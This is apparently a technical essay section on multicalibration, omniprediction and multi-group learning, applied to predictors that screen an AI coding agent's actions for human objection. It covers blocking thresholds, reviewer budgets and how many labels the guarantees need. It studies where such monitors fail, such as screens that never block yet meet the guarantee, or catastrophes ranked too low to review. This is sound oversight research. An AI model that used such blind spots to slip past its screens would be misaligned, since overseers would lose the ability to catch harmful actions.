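Ordinary training can produce a predictor like the one in the table. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to the coding agent. Suppose a third of actions are irreversible, half of each kind are long commands, and people object only to long reversible commands and short irreversible ones. A regression that adds up one effect for reversibility and one for length predicts 2/3 for every long command and 1/3 for every short one, whether it minimises squared error or the logistic loss common in machine learning. It is calibrated overall and right on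 average in each subclass, but its squared error on irreversible actions is 4/9 (about 0.44), compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5.

The problem gets worse as the subclass gets smaller. If only 2% of actions are irreversible, the same regression gives scores of 0.98 and 0.02. Among irreversible actions, it always gives the high score to the harmless ones and the low score to the harmful ones, so the loss there is about 0.96. This is worrying for screening an agent, because the actions people most want to catch are often a small minority.

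### Repairing the predictor

One round of patching fixes the predictor in the table. It replaces every score in each subclass with that subclass's objection rate at that score, changing all the scores at once. Long irreversible commands move from 0.6 to 0.4, and short ones from 0.4 to 0.6. Changing only these scores would spoil the overall calibration, because the actions scored 0.6 would then have an objection rate of 70%. The round avoids this by also moving reversible commands from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 0.2.

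| Brier loss | Irreversible | Reversible | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predictor before patching | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Predictor after patching | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Both tests now show zero error on irreversible actions. The patched scores differ from 0.5 by 0.1, so the predictor should win by 0.1² = 0.01, which matches the actual margin.

Patching one score at a time gives a different result. The first patch moves the long irreversible commands from 0.6 to 0.4, the same score as the short ones. The merged set has an objection rate of 50%, so the next patch sets all of it to 0.5. The loss on irreversible actions is then 0.25, which ties with the heuristic. The theorem guarantees no more than a tie, but the predictor no longer reflects that short commands are riskier.

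### How much of multicalibration the proof uses

Full multicalibration checks every score separately, but the proof uses only one weighted total for each subclass and one for each pair of a subclass and a heuristic. With 50 subclasses and 20 heuristics, that makes 1,050 totals to check, however many different scores the predictor gives.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues place this condition in a hierarchy they call low-degree multicalibration. At degree k, the tests weight the predictor's error by g times each power of f up to k − 1. Degree 1 uses g alone and is the same as multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the test weighted by gf, which the misleading predictor failed. At higher degrees, the tests check the scores in finer detail.

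Gopalan and colleagues prove that for squared error degree 2 is enough. They take α = 0 and compare the predictor with a listed function h over all actions. With p* as the true probabilities, they obtain

E[(h − p*)²] = E[(f − p*)²] + E[(h − f)²]

This is Pythagoras's theorem for the triangle formed by the truth, the predictor f and the heuristic, with the right angle at f. The side from the truth to the heuristic is the hypotenuse, so the heuristic cannot be closer to the truth than f is. The bound above is the same result for a single subclass, with an allowance for error.

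Degree 2 also implies that, within each listed subclass, the covariance between score and label equals the variance of the scores. Since a variance is never negative, scores cannot be negatively correlated with labels, as they were for irreversible commands. The scores also cannot vary more than the true probabilities do. If all payments were equally risky, a predictor that met the condition on payments exactly would have to give them all the same score.

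Gopalan and colleagues also tested this by fitting a neural network to census records and treating its outputs as the true probabilities, which let them measure quantities nobody normally observes. They then trained another network on labels drawn from those probabilities and adjusted it in three ways. Adjusting for multiaccuracy left the scores varying too much within subclasses. Degree-2 multicalibration corrected this and kept working on new data, while full multicalibration soon began to overfit the training sample. The experiment used five random datasets from one source, so it is only weak evidence about harm predictors. But someone who wants only the Brier guarantee has little reason to go beyond degree 2, though the finer checks matter more for other losses.

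### From best-in-class prediction to multi-group learning

The paper that introduced multicalibration already contained a version of the theorem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that for any list of subclasses and any set of benchmark predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared error less than 6α above that of the best benchmark. They called this "best-in-class" prediction and used it to reassure readers that their fairness condition barely reduces accuracy. For example, a company could take its most accurate neural network as the only benchmark and patch it to be multicalibrated while losing almost no accuracy.

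For each benchmark, their method groups the actions that the benchmark scores roughly the same and adds these sets to the list. On each large enough set, the multicalibrated predictor is at most about 6α worse than the benchmark, and it is better wherever the two differ by much. For an impact heuristic, the added sets are big changes and small changes. So the original theorem compares the predictor with the heuristic on all actions, on big changes and on small changes, but not on database operations. Covering database operations requires also listing the big and small changes within them.

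Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formulated the comparison on every subclass as a separate problem, now called multi-group learning. The goal is a single predictor whose loss on each listed group is at most ε above that of the best benchmark *for that group*. The claim about harm predictors is a special case in which the groups are subclasses and the benchmarks are heuristics.

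Different groups can have different best benchmarks. In the earlier example, the question about confidential files was best on file edits and the question about size was best on database operations, so using either one for everything could not have met the goal.

When groups don't overlap, one can use the best benchmark for each. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) extends this idea to overlapping groups with an algorithm called Prepend. Prepend starts with one benchmark and looks for a group on which another benchmark does clearly better. When it finds one, it puts an instruction to use that benchmark for the group's actions at the top of a list. Each new instruction lowers the overall loss by at least the group's share of actions times the improvement, so the process must stop.

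This method directly implements Christiano's "fall back on the heuristic". If the benchmarks include a trained harm predictor as well as the heuristics, the finished list roughly matches all of them on every listed subclass. In the file and database example, the list would be "for database operations use the size rule, otherwise use the harm predictor". This would reduce the loss on database operations from 0.3625 to 0.10 and the overall loss from 0.0475 to about 0.021.

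When subclasses overlap, the order of the instructions matters. Tosh and Hsu describe two situations, each with two rules and two overlapping subclasses. In both situations, each rule is wrong on half of one subclass and seven-eighths of the other. But the first rule has to be used on the overlap in one situation, and the second rule in the other. The wrong order adds 1/8 to the error on one of the subclasses. So knowing every rule's error on every subclass may not be enough to choose a rule for an action that belongs to two of them. The algorithm also has to check how accurate the rules are on the overlap itself.

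*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes the more direct approach of splitting the actions into regions, each containing actions that belong to exactly the same subclasses, and fitting each region separately. But 20 overlapping subclasses can create over a million regions, most of them with few or no verdicts. Multicalibration avoids this by making corrections only where a listed test finds an error.

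Like the proof, *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) and *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) bound an error averaged over all cases, then divide by the group's share of those cases.

Long lists are hard to audit when they produce too many pairs of a subclass and a heuristic to check one by one. Okoroafor also proves that, unless P = NP, a fast method for finding the best heuristic and another for finding the best-fitting subclass cannot in general be combined into a fast search for the best pair. This does not rule out learning a good predictor another way.

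Matching the benchmarks also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Rothblum and Yona point out that someone could choose benchmarks that all do badly on a particular group, and a predictor could then match the best of them and still be poor. Likewise, if an impact heuristic is hardly better than guessing on payments, a harm predictor could match it there and still be poor.

### Why some losses allow no such predictor

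Under Brier loss, the true objection probability is the best score for an action in every subclass. The same predictor is therefore ideal for all of them, and the only difficulty is getting close enough to it.

With other losses, the best heuristic for one subclass can conflict with the best heuristic for another. Rothblum and Yona give an example in which the loss combines accuracy with a heavy penalty for treating similar cases differently. To adapt it to an agent, suppose 80% of actions delete private temporary files, 10% delete shared temporary files, and 10% edit a shared calendar. The private deletions are harmless, but people object to the other two kinds of action. The loss counts the two kinds of deletion as similar. Among deletions, "never flag" does best, since it is wrong on only a ninth of them and treats them all alike. Among actions on shared resources, "always flag" is perfect.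 Deletions of shared files belong to both subclasses, so to match both heuristics, a screen would have to both flag them and let them through.

The average of a screen's miss rate and false-alarm rate, a more familiar measure, has the same defect. Rothblum and Yona note that earlier work by Blum and Lykouris had already ruled out a guarantee for this average. The guarantee fails because each rate depends on how common objections are in the subclass. If a fraction π of the subclass is objectionable, flagging an action with objection probability p lowers the miss rate in proportion to p/π and raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − π). Flagging therefore lowers the average exactly when p is greater than π. An action with a 30% chance of objection should be flagged in a subclass where people object to 10% of actions and allowed in one where they object to half. If the action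 belongs to both subclasses, no single decision is best for both.

Rothblum and Yona generalize this. They assume that each action, taken alone, has a single best prediction. Then, for a given loss, a suitable predictor exists for every list of groups and benchmarks exactly when one can find an optimal prediction for each action from that action and its own probability alone. To prove that this condition is necessary, they put each action in its own group and add one group containing every action. If the best predictions for the single actions don't together form the best predictor overall, any predictor must do worse than a benchmark on at least one of these groups.

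For losses that pass, the predictor is built through outcome indistinguishability. A tester receives a batch of actions with labels and scores, keeps those in subclass g, and checks whether the predictor's loss is lower than the heuristic's or close to it. When the labels are simulated from the predictor's scores, those scores are the true probabilities, so the predictor nearly always passes. If the tester cannot distinguish real labels from simulated ones, the predictor must nearly always pass on real labels too.

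The guarantee holds when the loss is the number of wrong yes-or-no verdicts, and *Panprediction* (2025) obtains it by thresholding a suitable predictor's scores at 0.5. It also holds when each miss and each false alarm carries a fixed penalty, because the best decision then depends only on the action's own probability.

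## Does the result hold when a missed harm costs more than a false alarm?

The result holds for any fixed pair of weights on missed harms and false alarms. But the predictor must pass different tests from the ones that guarantee a low Brier loss, and those tests must become more precise as the weight on missed harms increases.

Brier loss scores probabilities, but a screen must decide whether to allow or block each action. It can err by letting an objectionable action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how well AI supervisors handle this choice. Before each irreversible step in a simulated back office, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or substitutes a different step. The supervisor is told that disrupting an agent that was going to succeed counts against it, as does letting an agent make a mistake. In real use, letting a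 mistake through could do far more harm than an unnecessary disruption.

### When to block

Let C₀ be the cost of a false alarm and C₁ the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. If an action has probability p of being objectionable, blocking it costs (1 − p)C₀ on average, and letting it through costs pC₁. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C₀/(C₀ + C₁)

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold, t. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, t is 1/1001, or about 0.1%, so the screen should block even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

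In Christiano's example, 1% of big changes are objectionable. If a missed harm costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, never blocking a big change costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 false alarms per big change, while always blocking costs 0.99. A predictor that scores every big change at zero never blocks, so it costs about ten times as much as the crude rule of always blocking, although its Brier loss is only 0.0001 higher.

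Theorems in this area usually assume that losses are at most 1, so here every loss must be divided by 1,000. Never blocking then has a loss of 0.01 and always blocking has a loss of 0.00099, a gap of about 0.009. A guarantee with a slack of 0.01 would therefore allow a screen that never blocks. A slack of 0.001 would rule that out, but it equals the loss from one false alarm per action, so a screen that meets the guarantee could still have twice the loss of always blocking.

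Passing the tests for Brier loss isn't enough here. Suppose a predictor gives three equally large sets of actions the following scores:

| Score | Objection rate | Decision at t = 0.1% | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | Let through | 10 |
| 2% | 0% | Block | 1 |
| 4% | 5% | Block | 0.95 |

The errors are +1, −2 and +1 percentage points. They cancel both in a plain average and when weighted by the score, so the predictor satisfies degree-2 multicalibration exactly and has a lower Brier loss than any constant prediction. But the screen's average loss from missed harms and false alarms is about 4 per action, compared with 0.98 for blocking everything.

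### One predictor for many costs

A developer who knew how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm could train a classifier with that weighting. But the right weighting may be unknown at training time, and it may be very different for a hospital and a hobbyist running the same agent. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem for medicine, where the same prediction about an infectious disease might inform both whether someone goes for a stroll and whether they go to work in a nursing home.

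When a miss is worse than a false alarm, moving the cutoff of an existing classifier may not produce the best rule. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose an action has two measured features, u and w, and its chance of being objectionable is u/(u + w). If the two errors are equally bad, the best rule blocks when u > w. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule blocks when the chance exceeds 1/4, which means when 3u > w. A classifier that has learned only the difference u − w cannot reproduce the second rule at any cutoff, because two actions with the same difference can fall on opposite sides of that rule.

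An omnipredictor keeps that information. For every loss ℓ in a family and every heuristic h on a list, it satisfies

E[ℓ(k(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here k converts a score into the decision that would be best if the score were the true probability. For misses and false alarms, k is the rule "block above t". Changing how much each error counts changes k but not f, so nobody has to collect new verdicts.

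Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated for the listed heuristics is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. A loss that weights missed harms more heavily than false alarms qualifies if the screen may block with any probability between 0 and 1, because the expected loss then changes linearly with that probability.

The paper also shows that the guarantee may not cover rules that apply a cutoff to a listed function. If the list contains "number of files deleted" as a numerical score, the predictor might still do worse than the rule "block anything that deletes more than 1,000 files". Many impact heuristics have this form, so the list should include their cutoffs too.

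### From simulated labels to real ones

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a more direct argument, which also covers losses that aren't convex. It has three steps:

1. Start with labels simulated from f. On these, no rule using the same information can have a lower expected cost than acting on f.
2. Check that acting on f costs about the same with real labels as with simulated ones. This condition is decision outcome indistinguishability.
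3. Check that following the heuristic also costs about the same with both kinds of label. This is hypothesis outcome indistinguishability.

If each of the last two conditions holds to within ε, the loss on real labels from acting on f is at most 2ε higher than the loss from following the heuristic.

Both conditions are tests of the predictor's error. For a decision d, the cost with label 1 differs from the cost with label 0 by

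Δℓ(d) = ℓ(d, 1) − ℓ(d, 0)

Switching from simulated to real labels therefore changes the average cost by E[(y − f(x))Δℓ(d)]. For a screen, Δℓ is C₁ when it lets an action through and −C₀ when it blocks one. So the average costs under simulated and real labels will be nearly equal if the errors y − f(x) nearly cancel among the actions it blocks and also among those it lets through.

For misses and false alarms, the whole bound takes only a few lines. Let b_f be 1 when the screen based on f blocks an action and 0 when it doesn't, and define b_h in the same way for the heuristic. Blocking an action instead of letting it through changes its cost by C₀(1 − y) − C₁y, which equals −(C₀ + C₁)(y − t). So

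cost of f − cost of h = (C₀ + C₁) E[(b_h − b_f)(y − t)]

Now split y − t into (y − f) + (f − t). The second part can never favour the heuristic. Where only f blocks, its score is above t, and where only h blocks, the score of f is at most t, so (b_h − b_f)(f − t) is never positive. Dropping it leaves

cost of f − cost of h ≤ (C₀ + C₁)(E[b_h(y − f)] − E[b_f(y − f)]) ≤ 2(C₀ + C₁)α

where α bounds the error on the set that f blocks and the set that h blocks. To get the bound for a subclass g, run both tests inside g and divide by P(g), as with the Brier loss.

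When a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the bound is 2,002α. Keeping the excess below a tenth of a false alarm per action requires a test error of about 0.00005, and keeping it that low on a subclass containing a tenth of all actions requires about 0.000005. The predictor in the table has an error of 0.0033 on the set it blocks. That error accounts for the screen's high loss, though it might look small on an audit report.

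Costs can also vary between actions, since wrongly approving a bank transfer is usually worse than wrongly approving a draft email. Dwork and colleagues extend omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual case. In the derivation above, C₀ + C₁ would move inside the average, so the tests would weight each error by the costs for that action. If there are only a few cost levels, it is simpler to list each level as a subclass with its own threshold. Either approach requires knowing the costs before screening an action.

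### Step calibration and panprediction

The two tests above apply to one threshold. Step calibration covers every threshold at once. *Panprediction* defines it as the requirement that, for every subclass g, heuristic h and pair of cutoffs v and w,

|E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) ≤ v, h(x) ≤ w} | g]| ≤ ε/√P(g)

Among the actions in g that score at most v under the predictor and at most w under the heuristic, the number of objections should be close to the number the predictor implies. Setting w to 1 removes the heuristic from the test and leaves the checks for decision indistinguishability. Setting v to 1 removes the predictor's cutoff and leaves the checks for hypothesis indistinguishability.

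A screen may have more than two options, such as delaying an action or asking the user. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that cutoffs on f are still enough for decision indistinguishability. As the score rises, the best decision shifts towards options whose loss is relatively low if the action turns out objectionable, so Δℓ(k(v)) never increases. It is therefore a step function, which can be written as a weighted sum of cutoffs. For losses between 0 and 1, the weights add up to at most 3, so the error in the loss is at most three times the largest error at any cutoff.

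The heuristic's decisions have no such ordering, so *Panprediction* assumes a limit on how much a loss can rise and fall in total as the decision moves across its scale. All the standard losses meet this condition once rescaled.

Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, use the name "proper calibration" for the part of step calibration that concerns only the predictor's own scores. They prove that it is equivalent to decision indistinguishability for all bounded losses. Proper calibration is weaker than full calibration because errors at neighbouring scores can cancel. Suppose a hundred successive scores contribute errors that alternate between +0.001 and −0.001. The full calibration error is the sum of their absolute values, 0.1, but the total error below any cutoff is never more than 0.001. This cancellation matters little for a screen, because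 a screen divides the scores at only one point.

Cancellation across the threshold is much more serious. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that smooth calibration, whose tests change only gradually with the score, cannot replace full calibration in guarantees of this kind. Suppose half of all actions are objectionable and the costs are equal, so the threshold is 0.5. A predictor gives 0.499 to every objectionable action and 0.501 to every harmless one. The screen then gets every decision wrong, but a gradual test finds almost no error because it weights the two scores almost equally and their errors nearly cancel. A test with a sharp cutoff between the scores finds an error of about 0.25.

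A step-calibrated predictor is a panpredictor, meaning it meets the omniprediction guarantee inside every listed subclass. *Panprediction* gives the example of hospital staff who share one risk score but care about different patients and different mistakes. For an agent, the same predictor could serve both a payments team that fears missed harms and a test team that mostly wants to avoid interruptions. The number of labelled actions needed grows only slowly with the number of subclasses and heuristics.

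The slack inside a subclass g is a constant times ε/√P(g), so for a subclass with 1% of all actions it is ten times the slack over all actions. If the divisor were P(g), it would be a hundred times. The factor is smaller because step calibration is stricter on small subclasses. The error it allows, measured over all actions, is ε√P(g), which falls as the subclass shrinks.

This guarantee is still hard to meet when a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm. If the objection rate in that small subclass is 1% and a missed harm counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, ε must be below about 0.0009 to rule out a screen that never blocks, even if the constant is 1.

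### A fixed number of reviews

The threshold treats each false alarm as equally bad, however many there are. That may be reasonable when a screen only blocks actions, but people who review flagged actions have limited time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or getting more reviewers.

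A threshold cannot limit how many cases are flagged. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* that a threshold decision depends only on one case's score, while staying within a limit depends on the decisions about all the other cases. With a threshold of 0.1%, a screen that scores every big change at 1% flags all of them, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

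They treat the predictor's scores as true probabilities and find the best decisions that fit the budget. For reviews, this means people check the k highest-scoring actions. Finding the right cutoff takes a sample of actions but no new verdicts. They prove guarantees for a wide range of budgets and losses when the predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate within each of several non-overlapping groups.

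The competing heuristic could be Yudkowsky's fallback in *Low impact*, which sorts effects by size for the operators. Let T_f be 1 for the k actions with the highest scores under f and 0 for the rest, and let T_h do the same for the heuristic's ranking. If the errors on both sets are at most α, then

E[T_f · y] ≥ E[T_f · f] − α ≥ E[T_h · f] − α ≥ E[T_h · y] − 2α

The first and last steps use the error tests. The middle step holds because no set of k actions has a higher total score under f than the top k under f. So, out of N actions, the top k under f contain at most 2αN fewer objectionable actions than the top k under h. Breaking ties at the cutoff at random preserves the bound.

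A step-calibrated predictor passes these tests at every cutoff, so its ranking remains valid if a reviewer is ill or the team grows. The bound also allows for checks of different quality. Yudkowsky's ten checkers could do 40 detailed and 400 quick checks a day between them. Suppose a detailed check catches a share d of objectionable actions and a quick one catches a smaller share q. Giving the top 40 actions the detailed checks catches

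(d − q) × (objectionable actions in the top 40) + q × (objectionable actions in the top 440)

Each count is at most 2αN below the heuristic's, so the predictor's ranking leads to at most 2αNd fewer catches.

The theorem guarantees that the predictor's top 440 will contain about as many objectionable actions as the heuristic's, but a catastrophe may be missing from both. It therefore does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about a catastrophe ranked 1,000th, too low for the checkers to get to it.

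The result doesn't even guarantee that the predictor will find a catastrophe that the heuristic ranks first. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 actions a day. A single action can change a test result by at most 0.00001, so a realistic test would not detect a mistake about it. With α = 0.001, the allowed shortfall is also 200 actions, nearly half of what the team can check. With α = 0.00005, it is still 10.

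Better prediction alone would not solve this, because the ranking ignores how bad each action would be. If the catastrophic action has a 4% chance of being objectionable and 999 others have a 5% chance, ranking by the true probabilities also puts it 1,000th. Ranking by probability times severity would put the catastrophe first if it were a thousand times as bad as the others. The proof also holds if the tests weight each error by how bad it is, although they would still not detect a mistake about a lone catastrophe, because it is too rare.

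An impact heuristic could therefore also be used to estimate how severe a harm would be. For example, the amount of data a command would delete may predict poorly whether people will object, but reasonably well how much damage the command would do if they did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact or irreversible ones.

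### Goals that are not averages

All these guarantees concern losses averaged over separate actions, or limits on such averages. They don't cover a cap on the worst single outcome. Suppose one screen lets through ten actions that each do 1,000 units of damage, and another lets through one that does 10,000. If both screen the same number of actions, their average losses are equal, but only the first keeps every loss below 5,000. A predictor with a tiny average error can still be completely wrong about the one action that exceeds the cap.

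The guarantees also don't cover losses that depend on how decisions combine. In *ReplayRCA*, the supervisor may intervene only once in each run. If it stops a doubtful action early, it can't stop a worse one later, so the right decision depends on more than the current action's probability. Two steps may also be harmless separately but damaging together. A developer could treat a whole run as one action and predict whether people would object to it. The theorems would then apply to decisions about whole runs, but each run would provide only one labelled example.

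## How many labelled actions does the guarantee need?

Labelling an action takes time, because someone has to look at it and decide whether they object. The number of labels the guarantee needs depends on which tests the predictor must pass and on how small the listed subclasses are.

In the example used throughout this section, the list has 50 subclasses and 200 heuristics, the smallest subclass contains 1% of all actions, and the predictor's Brier loss may exceed each heuristic's by at most 0.01 within every subclass. The counts use natural logarithms and leave out constant factors, which can be large. They also assume that the labelled actions are a random sample of the actions the predictor will later score.

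### A fixed list of tests

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a finished predictor passes a single test, such as the average error weighted by membership in a subclass. With n labelled actions, the measured average usually misses the true one by about 1/√n, so measuring it to within α takes about 1/α² labels. Running more tests on the same labels costs little, because the chance of a badly wrong measurement shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. For a list of M tests, the auditor needs about

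log M / α²

labels, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number.

Learning a predictor that passes is harder than checking one, because the learner may fit coincidences in its labels. Noarov and Roth prove that about log M/α² labels are enough all the same. The core of their method goes through the labelled actions one at a time:

1. Give every test, and the negative of every test, a weight.
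2. For the next action, add up the tests according to their weights. Choose a score that keeps the weighted error close to zero or below it, whether or not the judge turns out to object. This sometimes requires a random choice between scores.
3. Look at the label, and raise the weight of each test that found an error.

The learner scores each action before it receives the label, so it cannot fit the score to that label. After n actions, the largest average error on any of the M tests falls to about √(log M/n). The final predictor picks one of the learner's n scoring rules at random each time it scores an action.

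Because of this randomness, an agent whose action was blocked could get a lower score by proposing it again. Fixing all the random choices in advance works when no single action is common, because the chance errors average out, but it can fail when some actions are common. Suppose half of all actions are a harmless command and the other half are a command that people always object to. A predictor scores the harmless command at 1/3 two times in three and at 2/3 otherwise, and scores the other command at 2/3 two times in three and at 1/3 otherwise. It is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the actions scored 1/3 are objectionable and two-thirds of those scored 2/3 are. But giving each command a fixed score of 1/3 or 2/3 leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6.

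Noarov and Roth solve this by using some of the labels to estimate the objection rate of each action that appears repeatedly, and allowing only scores near that estimate. The range is narrower for more common actions, so it matters less which score within it the predictor uses. The resulting predictor always gives the same action the same score and needs no more labels than the random version, apart from logarithmic factors.

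In the example, the Brier guarantee needs 10,050 tests, one for each subclass and one for each pair of a subclass and a heuristic. The natural logarithm of 10,050 is 9.2. The slack in a subclass is 4α/P(g), so a slack of 0.01 in a subclass with 1% of actions requires α = 0.000025. The guarantee then needs 9.2/0.000025², or about 15 billion, labelled actions.

Covering every ratio of missed harms to false alarms adds little to the number of labelled actions needed. It requires checks at every cutoff on the score, but even 40,000 cutoffs for each pair raise the logarithm only from 9.2 to 19.8.

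### Calibration at every score

Calibration is more expensive because errors at different scores cannot cancel. For calibrated multiaccuracy, α is the larger of two numbers: the biggest error on any listed test, and the total calibration error over all actions. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* proves that if the predictor may choose its scores at random, the number of labels needed in the worst case is about

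log M / α² + 1/α^(5/2)

If each action must have a fixed score, the second term becomes (log M)^(1/3)/α^(8/3). Unlike in the previous case, allowing random scores reduces the number of labels needed.

The exponent 5/2 comes from how the predictor rounds its scores. It must use a limited number of different scores, r, so that each one gets enough labels. With n labels, calibrating r scores leaves an error of about √(r/n). Rounding to the nearest allowed score adds up to about 1/r, and balancing the two errors gives α ≈ n^(−1/3), or α^(−3) labels. The predictor can instead round up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average score unchanged. If it also spaces the allowed scores well, most of the rounding errors at neighbouring scores cancel, and rounding adds only about 1/r². Balancing the errors then gives α ≈ n^(−2/5), or α^(−5/2) labels.

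Full multicalibration computes the same sum of errors within each listed subclass and takes the largest. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about α^(−3) labels are necessary and sufficient, and Noarov and Roth's method achieves this with fixed scores. The formula for a list of tests explains this number. A sum of absolute errors equals the largest total you can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each score. With 1/α different scores, there are 2^(1/α) ways to choose the signs, and each is a test. The logarithm of the number of tests is therefore about 1/α, and dividing by α² gives α^(−3).

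The original patching algorithm needs about α^(−7) labels by the same measure. Much of the difference comes from reusing labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues controlled the effect of this reuse with differential privacy, which limits how much any single label can influence the next patch. Using their measure, which counts errors inside a subclass, they obtained log M/(α^(11/2)γ^(3/2)), where γ is the smallest subclass's share of actions. A simpler analysis would have given log M/(α⁶γ⁶).

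The table applies each formula to the test error in the example.

| Condition | What α measures | Labels for α = 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tests | Largest error on any one test | 15 billion |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | That error, or the total calibration error over all actions if larger | 330 billion |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | The same | 3.9 trillion |
| Multicalibration | Total calibration error in the worst subclass | 64 trillion |
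| Multicalibration by the 2018 algorithm | The same | 1.6 × 10³² |

Calibrated multiaccuracy is a poor choice for this purpose. It needs over 20 times as many labelled actions as the listed tests, and a predictor that satisfies it can still do worse than a heuristic within a subclass.

### Why multicalibration needs so many

The lower bound of α^(−3) comes from a simple family of examples. Suppose an agent uses about 1/α different commands, all equally often. From the safest command to the riskiest, the objection rates rise in nearly even steps, but each rate is about α above or below its evenly spaced value. The learner doesn't know which rates are above and which are below. The list contains a fairly small number of subclasses, designed so that weighted combinations of them approximate "all commands up to this one" for every command in the order.

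A predictor that is multicalibrated on this list has to be accurate on individual commands. Among the commands it scores at 20%, those with true rates below 20% all come before those with true rates above 20%, because the true rates only rise along the order. Combinations of the listed subclasses can separate these two groups, so overestimates in one cannot cancel out underestimates in the other. The predictor's average error per command is therefore no bigger than its multicalibration error, up to a logarithmic factor.

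But a predictor this accurate reveals which steps are high and which are low. Detecting a shift of α in one command's objection rate takes about 1/α² labels for that command, and there are 1/α commands, so the total is about 1/α³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* makes this counting argument precise with Fano's inequality, which limits how much a sample can reveal about a hidden message. The paper allows predictors to choose scores at random, so the bound applies to them too.

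The hard lists have to get longer, though only slowly, as α shrinks. For a fixed number of subclasses, α^(−2) labels are enough once α is small enough, because a learner can fit each region of overlap separately. But 50 subclasses can create 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵, so this approach doesn't help in the example.

The claim about heuristics follows from the much shorter list of tests, so nothing here shows that it needs α^(−3) labels. Even the 15 billion labels for that list are an overestimate.

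### Counting labels inside a subclass

The 15 billion figure is so large mainly because the proof measures errors over all actions and then divides by the subclass's share. For a subclass with 1% of actions, this makes the required α a hundred times smaller and the number of labels 10,000 times larger. But the other 99% of actions count as zero in the tests for that subclass and add no noise, so the accuracy of the measurement depends on how many labelled actions fall inside the subclass.

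Tosh and Hsu give an algorithm whose bound depends on that number. It treats each pair of a subclass and a heuristic as a rule that applies only to actions in the subclass. For each labelled action, it looks at the rules that apply, predicts with a weighted mixture of them, and then shifts weight towards those that did well. Learning theorists call this setting "sleeping experts", since each rule is inactive most of the time. The algorithm's excess loss in a subclass with n_g labelled actions is at most about

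√(log(number of pairs) / n_g)

With 10,000 pairs and a slack of 0.01, n_g has to be 9.2/0.01², or about 92,000. A random sample would need 9.2 million actions to include that many from the smallest subclass, still 1,600 times fewer than 15 billion.

Tosh and Hsu's predictor chooses among the heuristics' scores at random. For Brier loss, it can instead report the average of the scores it might have drawn, because the squared error of an average score is never greater than the average of the squared errors. Their simpler Prepend algorithm has a weaker bound, and in the example it would need roughly 50 times as many labels, or 4.6 million in the smallest subclass.

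The number of labels needed in *Panprediction* depends on the size of the subclass in the same way. Its slack is ε/√P(g), so the example needs ε = 0.001. The paper's method for random predictors requires about ε^(−2) labels, which is again about 9.2 million with the logarithm included. Its method for fixed predictors requires about ε^(−3), or 9.2 billion. Noarov and Roth later showed that ε^(−2) labels are enough for fixed predictors too.

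A developer can pick out rare kinds of action to label instead of waiting for them to turn up. If the ten checkers that Yudkowsky imagined did only their 400 quick checks a day between them, they would need 63 years to label 9.2 million actions, but 230 days to label 92,000 picked from the smallest subclass. The learner then has to reweight the labels, because oversampling one subclass changes the mix of actions in every subclass that overlaps with it.

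The missing constants are a bigger problem. Tosh and Hsu's published bound on the excess loss is

60√(D/n_g) + 16D/n_g

where D is 2 log(number of pairs) + log(64/δ) and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ at 5%, D is about 26, and the smallest subclass would need more than 900 million labels. Noarov and Roth's bound has a similar feature. It adds 100 to the logarithm of the number of tests, which is about 10 in the example, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Constants like these usually reflect a convenient proof and say little about how well the algorithm performs, but without better ones the theorem cannot vouch for a predictor trained on 92,000 labels.

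Testing the finished predictor on fresh labels gives a much better guarantee. Because these labels played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality applies with small, known constants. With about 244,000 fresh labels in each subclass, there is a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 comparisons between the predictor and a heuristic understates the predictor's true disadvantage by more than 0.01. So it makes sense to use the theorems to choose a training method and to rely on a separate test for the actual margin.

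### What the slack hides when harm is rare

All of these numbers are for a slack of 0.01, which is too large to be useful where objections are rare. Suppose people object to 1% of the actions in a subclass. A predictor that scores every action at zero has a Brier loss of 0.01 there. No heuristic can have a loss below zero, so this predictor is within 0.01 of every possible heuristic and meets the guarantee without any labels.

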